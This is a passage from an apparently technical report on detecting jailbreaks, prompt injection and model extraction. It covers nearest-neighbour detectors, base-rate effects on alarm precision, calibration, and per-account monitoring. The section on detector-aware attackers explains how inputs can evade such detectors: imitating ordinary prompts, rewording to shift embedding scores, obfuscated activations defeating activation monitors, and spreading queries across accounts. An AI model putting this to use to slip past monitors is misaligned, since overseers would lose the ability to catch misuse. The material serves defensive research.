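Approximate search avoids most of these comparisons. One method divides the stored vectors into clusters in advance. With 1,000 clusters of 1,000 vectors each, the detector first compares the new vector with the 1,000 cluster centres, then searches only the ten closest clusters. That takes 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. Another method links each stored vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the new vector.

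Both methods can miss a true neighbour that lies just outside the part they search, so the k-NN distance can be too large but never too small. This error causes extra false alarms in a benign-only detector and missed attacks in a detector that uses a bank of known attacks. The operator should score the calibration set with the same approximate search so that the threshold reflects the error.

A smaller reference set may make approximation unnecessary. Sun and colleagues' image detector worked about as well with a random 1% of its reference set when they reduced k to match. For a reference set of a million prompts, 1% is 10,000 vectors, which take up 41 MB.

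With a set that small, running the encoder takes most of the time. kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt with 100 stored examples. ZEN is even slower for the size of its reference set, because TabPFN has to process that set along with each new batch. It scored about 3,500 inputs a minute on one A100 graphics card, and its largest reference set had 10,000 examples.

Ganguly and colleagues measured how much time T3 adds in vLLM, a widely used system for running language models. T3 ran on the same H200 graphics card as the model and checked replies in batches of 32, about every 20 words, as the model generated them. Generating replies to 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds with T3 and 6.34 without it, an overhead of 1.5%. For 5,000 prompts, the times were 40.29 and 38.01 seconds, an overhead of 6.0%. Most of T3's work ran when the card would otherwise have been idle.

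The test was much smaller than a real deployment. T3 had only 1,000 reference examples, compared with about 40,000 in its main accuracy tests, so we can learn little from the figures about the overhead of searching a large set. The language model, OPT-125M, has 125 million parameters, while one of T3's three encoders alone has about 600 million. A larger language model takes longer to write each word, so T3 would take up a smaller share of the total time, but the model might also leave less idle capacity and memory on the card.

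Checking replies after the model has finished is simpler. T3 took 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch of 8 to 64 replies, or about 2.4 milliseconds per reply in the largest batches. DuoGuard, a small trained classifier, was faster at 41 to 108 milliseconds per batch. MD-Judge, a much larger safety model, took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds.

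## What rare attacks do to the value of an alarm

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, including 100 attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The detector flags 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. This happens despite decent error rates because harmless prompts outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to 1.

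### Precision from error rates

If b is the base rate, a share b · TPR of all inputs are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − b) · FPR are harmless inputs that it flags. Therefore

precision = b · TPR / (b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR).

In the example, precision is 0.9%. Catching every attack would raise it only to 1.0%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms among 999,900 harmless prompts. The table shows precision at other base rates, with the TPR still at 90%.

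| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by TPR / FPR. In the example, the ratio is 90, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of 1 to 111.

Ganguly and colleagues appear to have set T3's threshold so that 95% of safe prompts passed, which is an FPR of 5%. The ratio of detection rate to FPR can then be at most 20, so if 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, no more than 0.2% of alarms would be real even if T3 caught every attack. On JailbreakBench, the better version of T3 caught about 55% of harmful prompts, a ratio of 11. Plain k-NN caught 4.5% of HarmBench's harmful prompts while flagging 5% of safe ones, so a prompt it flagged was slightly less likely to be harmful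 than one picked at random.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this arithmetic to network security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy alone. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

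Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. He assumed the number of intrusions because he found it hard to get real figures. A detector with an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day. Two-thirds of its alarms would be real if it caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

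One person could perhaps investigate 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing so if nearly all were false. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of people who monitor power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. He expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would log more events without a matching rise in intrusions.

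### How common attacks are

Researchers choose the share of attacks in a test set, so it is a poor guide to the share in real traffic. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) and *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) both test prompt-injection detectors, but with very different attack shares. The last column shows the precision that the detector in the opening example would have on each test set.

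| Test set | Attacks | Harmless inputs | Attack share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, all data | 41,981 | 5,630 | 88% | 99.9% |
| Biswas, jailbreaks | 396 | 398 | 50% | 99% |
| Ganguly and colleagues, OR-Bench | 600 | 1,500 | 29% | 97% |
| Ganguly and colleagues, HILL | 46 | 250 | 16% | 94% |
| Biswas, scams and misinformation planted in documents | 60 | 778 | 7% | 87% |

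In Fu and colleagues' month-long trial of IDSMorph on a live network, less than 0.0005% of traffic records were malicious or anomalous. But that figure counts records rather than attacks, and a team of testers decided when to attack. Axelsson's 0.002% counts events and is a guess. Neither figure applies to prompts, so an operator without local data has to plan for a range of attack rates. A range from 1 attack in 100 prompts to 1 in 100,000 seems reasonable, but it is an assumption, and at an FPR of 1%, precision varies across it by a factor of several hundred.

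The operator can't work out the base rate from the number of alarms. With no attacks, the detector in the example would flag 1.000% of prompts, and with 1 attack in 10,000 it would flag 1.009%. To tell these rates apart, the operator would need to know the FPR to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Labelling a random sample isn't much easier, since 10,000 prompts would contain one attack on average.

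The base rate also depends on where the text comes from. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, January 2025) treats ordinary chat messages as free of prompt injections, because users are unlikely to attack themselves. If that is right, nearly every injection alarm on such messages is false. Users do send jailbreaks, however, so a jailbreak detector has to screen the same messages.

Jailbreak attempts often come in groups, because an attacker may try many versions of a prompt from one account. Suppose an ordinary user sends 100 prompts and the detector flags each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance of ten or more alarms is less than one in ten million, so an account with that many is worth investigating, even though a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. But one user's false alarms aren't independent, since a customer who writes in Welsh, for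 example, might set off the detector with every message.

For attacks hidden in retrieved documents, the base rate depends on who can write to the source. It might be close to zero for a company's own product database and much higher for an open inbox. It can also change suddenly, because many users' requests may retrieve the same planted page. If an agent reads 20 documents per task and the detector has an FPR of 1% on each, 18% of tasks would trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

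### PromptShield and very low false positive rates

Jacob and colleagues argued that because attacks are rare, detectors should be judged at very low false-positive rates, and they measured detectors at those rates. Their own detector was Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. They tested it on about 24,000 examples from other datasets but did not report what share were attacks. The precision columns show the precision calculated from its results at two possible base rates.

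| FPR | PromptShield TPR | Meta's PromptGuard TPR | PromptShield precision, 1 in 1,000 | PromptShield precision, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 12.8% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 12.4% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 9.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 49% | 9% |

PromptShield was far better than the earlier detectors. But if only 1 in 10,000 inputs were an attack, it would have to miss more than half of the attacks for 9% of its alarms to be real.

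AUROC was a poor guide to performance at low FPRs. PromptGuard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at an FPR of 1% it caught only 13% of attacks, while InjecGuard caught 20%.

The results at the lowest FPR are uncertain, because a rate of 0.05% on 24,000 examples allows at most 12 false alarms. At that rate, a version trained on only 5,000 examples did slightly better than the full one, which may be chance. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test data and later wrote that they should have used separate validation data.

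Some detectors can't reach a very low FPR at any useful threshold. A smaller version of PromptShield couldn't reach an FPR of 0.05%, apparently because too many harmless inputs shared the top score. Nearest-neighbour detectors that count votes can have the same problem. With five neighbours at a single layer, there are only six possible scores. If 0.1% of harmless prompts get five malicious votes, the FPR can't go below 0.1% unless the threshold is set so high that the detector never flags anything.

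Jacob and colleagues also trained a version without chat messages. At an FPR of 0.05% on application data, it caught 71% of injections, compared with 54% for the version trained on both kinds of data. But at the same threshold it flagged 0.32% of chat messages, compared with 0.06% for the version trained on both. The specialised version is therefore better for an operator who can keep ordinary chat away from the detector.

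### Calibration and deferral

Some operators may want a probability rather than an alarm. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 are attacks. Calibration depends on the base rate. If a detector is calibrated on data that is half attacks, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the input is an attack. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%.

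An operator who knows the base rate can correct for the rarity of attacks, but the correction doesn't change how the inputs are ranked, so it can't improve the true-positive rate at any given false-positive rate.

Lan and colleagues tested whether better probabilities lead to better decisions. They compared Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, with two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and with GPT-5.5 acting as a judge.

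| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.897 | 8.4% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.757 | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.714 | 0.9% |

None of the detectors could block inputs automatically at a low false-positive rate. The smallest did slightly worse than flagging inputs at random. After Lan and colleagues rescaled the larger Prompt Guard's scores on separate data, Jev's probabilities were not consistently better calibrated than those scores.

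The next test was deferral, in which a detector decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to the GPT-5.5 judge. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the three systems had to send 91.9% to 92.6% of inputs to the judge, and they still blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. Much of the blocking probably came from the judge, whose threshold was so cautious that it had flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs in the calibration data.

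Since 88% of the test inputs were attacks, the share sent to the judge would be different in normal use, but probably still large. In the best case, about 43,750 inputs went to the judge. Even if these included all 41,981 attacks, the rest would make up about 31% of the harmless inputs. A service with similar harmless inputs and few attacks would therefore send at least about 31% of its traffic to the judge.

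Biswas's results help explain why deferral works so poorly. He set the threshold for each of three detectors on one dataset and kept it fixed on others. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was at least 99%, so a rule that defers uncertain cases won't catch them. Nearest-neighbour detectors probably have a similar weakness, because an attack that closely resembles an ordinary prompt gets a small distance rather than one near the threshold.

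Average calibration error can hide confidently missed attacks when attacks are rare. Biswas proves that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses add at most m/N to the average error. Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.907 on the 60 attacks planted in documents, but 0.062 on the whole set of 838 inputs. If 1 in 10,000 inputs were an attack, missed attacks would add at most 0.0001.

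### A lone attack among T3's test prompts

A low base rate reduces the precision of every detector, and may also make T3 catch a smaller share of attacks. Two of its four statistics, recall and coverage, depend on the other test prompts, and T3 missed far more harmful prompts without them.

T3 surrounds each prompt with a ball that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. When similar attacks are scored together, their balls are too small to contain any reference examples, so their recall and coverage are 0. In a simulation for Forte, the image detector on which T3 is based, Ganguly and colleagues generated 1,000 ordinary points and 100 outliers, which they shifted by 3 standard deviations in every dimension and apparently scored as a separate group. In 200 dimensions, two outliers are typically √(2 × 200) = 20 apart, but an outlier and an ordinary point are √(400 + 9 × 200) ≈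 47 apart, so a ball with a radius of about 20 around an outlier doesn't reach the ordinary points.

If a single outlier instead arrives in a batch of ordinary points, its neighbours in the batch and the reference points are all about 47 away. Its ball must be large enough to reach the ordinary points in the batch, so it will usually contain reference points too.

The earlier calculation that a safe prompt has an average recall of k/n works wherever the prompt lies, as long as the reference examples and the other n − 1 test prompts come from the same distribution. A lone attack among safe prompts therefore has the same average recall as a safe prompt. Its average coverage is also the same, because coverage depends only on how those examples and prompts rank by distance from the new prompt. T3 would have to rely on precision and density to detect the attack.

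At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in ten batches of 1,000 prompts contains an attack. Measuring the radius against the reference set wouldn't solve the problem, because the ball would then always extend to the k-th nearest reference example, so recall and coverage would be the same for every prompt.

This is an inference from T3's definitions that Ganguly and colleagues did not test, and it assumes that safe traffic resembles the reference set. They could test it by keeping the attacks, density model and threshold the same while varying how common attacks are in each batch. Each attack would be scored first as the only one in a batch of safe prompts, then in batches where attacks make up 1%, 10% and 50% of the prompts. If the TPR stayed the same, the inference would be wrong. If the TPR fell towards the level for precision and density alone as attacks became rarer, T3's published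 results would overstate how well it detects rare attacks.

### Confirming a low false positive rate

Even when a detector's FPR is low enough, it takes many harmless inputs to show this. If the FPR is f, the chance of no false alarms among N independent harmless inputs is (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/N, so an operator who sees no false alarms among 30,000 inputs can be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 0.01%. Any false alarms increase the number needed:

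| FPR to rule out | No false alarms | One false alarm | Three false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 480 | 780 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,800 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 48,000 | 78,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 480,000 | 780,000 |

Collecting more than the minimum is usually wise, because a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.005% would have only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 inputs without a false alarm.

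Most of the test sets above are far too small for this. Even if none of the 250 safe prompts in Ganguly and colleagues' HILL test had raised a false alarm, the test could have ruled out only an FPR above 1.2%. With no false alarms on their 5,630 harmless inputs, Lan and colleagues could have ruled out an FPR above 0.05%.

The operator can run the detector on a random sample of real traffic and label only the inputs it flags, not all 30,000, because an input that passes can't be a false alarm. The sample should cover different days and kinds of use, since thousands of copies of one automated message give little more evidence than a single copy.

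### When a weak alarm is still useful

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having if responding to it takes little effort. One possible response is to run a slower, more accurate check on the flagged inputs. In Lan and colleagues' tests, the GPT-5.5 judge took 3.9 seconds per input, so checking a million prompts one after another would take 45 days. Checking only the 10,089 that the detector in the opening example flags would take 11 hours.

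Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. Lan and colleagues assigned illustrative penalties of 100 to a missed attack, 1 to a blocked harmless input and 0.5 to a review. The table applies these penalties to the million prompts. For the judge, it uses the error rates measured at a threshold of 0.5, where the judge caught 83% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless inputs.

| Policy | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Total cost |
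|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Block every flagged prompt | 10 | 9,999 | 11,000 |
| Send flagged prompts to the judge | 25 | 1,300 | 8,900 |
| Send flagged prompts to a perfect reviewer | 10 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Send every prompt to a perfect reviewer | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |

With these costs, blocking every flagged prompt is worse than having no detector, but reviewing the flagged prompts is better. The judge raises precision from 0.9% to about 5%, which is still too low to justify calling a security team each time.

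These figures assume that the judge is as accurate on flagged prompts as on others, which may be optimistic. The harmless prompts that a nearest-neighbour detector flags are unusual, and the judge may misclassify them as attacks for the same reason. The operator should therefore measure the judge's FPR on harmless prompts that the detector has flagged.

Other mild responses to an alarm include asking the user to confirm before an agent sends an email, or withholding payment tools for one task. A false alarm then delays the user by a few seconds instead of causing a refusal. But no later check can catch an attack that the detector misses, so a detector used this way needs a high TPR more than a very low FPR.

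## Attackers who know the detector is there

Most of the tests described so far used attacks written without the detector in mind. A detector-aware attacker knows a detector is present and chooses inputs to evade it. Nearest-neighbour distance offers no guarantee against such an attacker, because a harmful input can resemble ordinary ones. Operators can make evasion harder, mainly by adding other kinds of evidence and by looking at many inputs together.

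### What the attacker may know

*AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of a defence from those who know it is active but don't know its exact rule. Its experiments replay fixed attacks, so they test only unaware attackers. With a nearest-neighbour detector, it also matters which parts the attacker knows.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can work out |
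|---|---|
| Only the verdicts | Whether each submitted input passed |
| The encoder | How far apart any two of the attacker's own texts are, but not their scores |
| The encoder and the reference set | The score of any text |
| The encoder, the reference set and the threshold | The verdict on any text, without submitting it |

In the last case, the operator can't detect the failed attempts by monitoring the service. T3's encoders and reference collections are public, so an operator who copied its setup would hide little from attackers. A reference set built from private traffic is harder to obtain, but anyone who has used a shop's chatbot can guess what its ordinary messages look like.

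### The accepted region

When the score is the distance to the k-th nearest example, a benign-only detector accepts every point with at least k reference examples within the threshold distance. With k = 1, the accepted region is made up of a ball around each stored example. Raising k shrinks the region, and raising the threshold enlarges it. Adding examples also enlarges it, which is why deliberate contamination of the reference set is dangerous. When attacks are rare, the detector needs a very low false positive rate, which requires a high threshold and therefore a large accepted region.

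The detector is safe against a fully informed attacker only if every input it accepts is harmless. Its true positive rate on a fixed set of attacks measures only the share of those attacks it flags, so a detector with a rate of 100% could still accept many other harmful inputs.

Harmful inputs that resemble ordinary ones probably exist for most detectors. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of Llama 3 8B on several kinds of request. Jailbreaks fell near questions that models refuse, but requests that each sought one innocent-looking part of a harmful task fell mostly near questions that models answer. These positions come from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, but a trained classifier also did worse on the partial requests. After fine-tuning on examples of both, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC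 of 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the partial requests.

### How far a rewording can move the score

Suppose a prompt has vector x and score s(x), and a change to the prompt moves its vector by a distance d, to y. The k examples nearest to x are all within s(x) of it, so by the triangle inequality they are all within s(x) + d of y. The score of y is therefore at most s(x) + d. The same argument in the other direction gives

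|s(y) − s(x)| ≤ ‖y − x‖ = d.

The bound also holds when the score is the mean distance to the k nearest examples. A score that subtracts one k-NN distance from another, as RCS-KCD's does, can change by up to 2d. A score that counts neighbours' votes has no such bound, because a tiny movement can replace a malicious neighbour with a benign one. With five neighbours at one layer, that lowers the score by 0.2.

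In the worked example at the start, the prompt's third-nearest example was 0.63 away. With a threshold of 0.50, the prompt will still raise an alarm after any change that moves its vector by less than 0.13. For vectors of length 1, that means a cosine similarity of more than about 0.992 between the old and new vectors. Many rewordings probably move the vector further than 0.13, so the guarantee covers little.

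The score itself is therefore stable, and the uncertainty lies in how the encoder maps text to vectors. For images, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that stretches the distance between two images by a factor of at least K_L and at most K_U. A change of size e in the image then moves a k-NN score by at most K_U · e. Text has no equally natural measure of a change's size, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

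An operator can roughly estimate the size of the problem by rewording ordinary prompts without changing their meaning and measuring how far the vectors move. If the vectors often move further than the gap between the threshold and the scores of known attacks, the bound offers little practical protection.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that attackers can also defeat monitors of a model's activations, including out-of-distribution detectors.

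### Imitation in networks and in prompts

Attackers who imitate normal traffic are an old concern in network security. Fu and colleagues list imitation among the main challenges for IDSMorph, because normal traffic has regular packet sizes, which make it easy to model but also easy to copy. They assume the attacker knows the network's services and how clients typically use them, but controls fewer than half of its devices.

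Even an attacker who closely imitates normal traffic still has to move data or reach a service. Suppose someone wants to steal 10 GB from a company where a typical upload is 1 MB. Matching that size would take 10,000 uploads. Each might look normal, but a detector that tracks how clients use services can still pick up their number and destination.

*DoubtProbe* (2026), a jailbreak defence, describes the nearest equivalent for prompts. A successful jailbreak has to pass the defence while keeping enough harmful intent to draw an unsafe reply. This constrains attackers less tightly, because one short message may be enough and the same intent can be worded in many ways. T3 did catch most of the harmful requests worded as learning questions, but it may have been detecting their style.

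Prompt injection is closer to the network case because a planted instruction has to make an agent do something, such as send an email or a payment. The operator can check that action even when the text looks ordinary.

The constraint is strongest for model extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers, because extraction takes many queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added simulated extraction campaigns to real chat logs and trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. The campaigns that evaded every detector improved the small model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

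Khilar also proves a limit on what any detector can do about perfect imitation, and the same reasoning works for single prompts. If a share π of ordinary prompts is indistinguishable from the attacks, the detector must flag those prompts as often as it flags attacks. The false positive rate is then at least π · TPR, so

TPR ≤ FPR / π.

If 1% of ordinary prompts look exactly like the attacks and the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, no detector that uses only the prompts can catch more than 10% of attacks. A better encoder can't raise this limit, but other kinds of evidence might.

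### Combining signals

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends monitoring activations alongside independent filters on inputs and outputs. It describes activation monitors as harder to bypass than text filters in many cases. They can also be inexpensive to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost. A probe, which is a small classifier on activations, instead uses values the monitored model has already computed. However, the paper's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks.

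If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is about 2%. But an attacker who knows about both detectors can look for inputs that both accept, so the benefit of a second detector depends on how much harm those inputs can do. Adding a second distance formula on the same activations may help little, since the formulas mostly succeeded and failed together in Johnston and colleagues' tests.

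Signals of different kinds can overlap much less. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared a word list with a moderation model's harassment flags on 1.5 million user messages. Of the messages flagged by at least one method, only about 7% were flagged by both. The word list caught jailbreak templates that contained no toxic language. But the two methods had partly different targets, so the low overlap doesn't show that their errors on the same attacks would be independent.

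The study also suggests that many attackers don't adapt. The word list flagged 6,403 messages as jailbreak attempts, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts, and one template accounted for 191 of them. A detector may still stop people who paste in a familiar jailbreak, even if a determined attacker could evade it.

### Limiting feedback

An attacker who knows only the detector's verdicts has to learn from the service's responses, so the operator can slow that learning by revealing less. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) note in *Blacklight* that the number of queries needed to attack an image classifier depends on how much information the classifier returns. By the same logic, a prompt detector shouldn't show users a prompt's distance score or the nearest stored example.

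*DoubtProbe* withholds the model's reply until the verdict is final, so the attacker never sees a partial answer. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) suggests banning a suspicious account after a random number of further queries, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell what caused the ban. The delay also gives the attacker those extra queries, and vague refusals frustrate customers who set off a false alarm. None of these papers measures how much such limits would slow an attacker probing a nearest-neighbour detector for prompts.

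### Comparing an account's own queries

Chen and colleagues proposed the random delay as part of a detector that compares each query with earlier ones from the same account. The comparison is meant to catch attempts to create adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker without access to the classifier's internals typically submits thousands of similar images to see how the label changes.

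The detector stores the embeddings of an account's recent images and computes the mean distance from each new image to its 50 nearest neighbours among them. It raises an alarm when this distance is small, whereas the benign-only rule does so when the distance is large. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder to keep altered copies of an image close together. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images arriving in random order.

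One standard attack took an average of about 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, while another took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off about one alarm per 51 queries. The detector clears its memory after each alarm and needs 50 stored images before it can raise another, so it was detecting these attacks almost as fast as it could. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but if each alarm cancels an account, the attacker needs hundreds of accounts to produce one altered image.

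*Blacklight* compares each image with recent queries from all accounts, using short fingerprints that are quick to match. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, and rejecting every detected query reduced the attacks' success rate to zero.

Catching more probing in this way means flagging more ordinary queries. Hooda and colleagues show that the detection rate can be no higher than the probability that

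size of the attacker's change ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − FPR),

where M is the average distance between ordinary images. This bound isn't much help in choosing a threshold, because lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% changes the right-hand side by less than 1%. In their experiments, however, the trade-off was clear, and it got worse as the attacker's queries became more varied.

Ordinary queries can also be close together. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera. This is probably more common with prompts, since people revise a cover letter several times and developers rerun a test with small changes. Closeness is probably better evidence of probing when several of the account's queries have also raised alarms for other reasons.

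### Versions for language models

The language-model versions mostly look for accumulated signs of misuse instead of close repetition. Brown and colleagues keep the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history and ask a language model to judge them together. With Llama 3 70B, the AUROC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. False positives still rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a small part of a user's history.

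*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records which potentially harmful capabilities a user has obtained across sessions. It caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. A third detector used embeddings to select the 20 messages closest to descriptions of harmful capabilities, then had a language model judge them. It caught 72.0%, so a nearest-neighbour search can be a useful first step. The test assumed that each attacker used one account and did not adapt to the detector.

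*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) tracks the embeddings of successive messages within one conversation. Its trained network reached an F1 of 0.84 on jailbreaks spread over several messages, compared with 0.67 for Llama Prompt Guard 2.

An operator may find it hard to tell how well such detectors work. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) used simulated data to score a session-level detector against the true labels and against the incomplete labels a safety team would have. The area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.993 with the true labels and 0.313 with the incomplete ones.

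Attackers can also use many accounts, so some detectors examine traffic from several accounts at once. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use a frozen text encoder to compare batches of 1,500 queries with past benign traffic, and set the threshold without attack data. A batch scores high when its queries are more similar to one another than to benign queries. The detector flagged 0.3% of benign batches, 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% of batches in which 5% did.

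The same method did worse in Khilar's tests on real chat traffic, giving false alarms in 11.6% of weeks with a threshold meant to give them in 1%. Khilar's own detector looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, it caught simple extraction campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. However, in earlier tests, harmless groups running a standard set of maths questions set it off about 80% of the time. The simulated attackers also controlled at least 14% of the accounts, and no detector was usable when they controlled 2.5% or less.

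Information from outside the queries, such as payment details, can help link accounts. Khilar tested a case in which the operator had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts. Comparing those accounts' queries with the queries from other accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. The test used an idealised threshold and assumed the operator knew how many accounts were involved.
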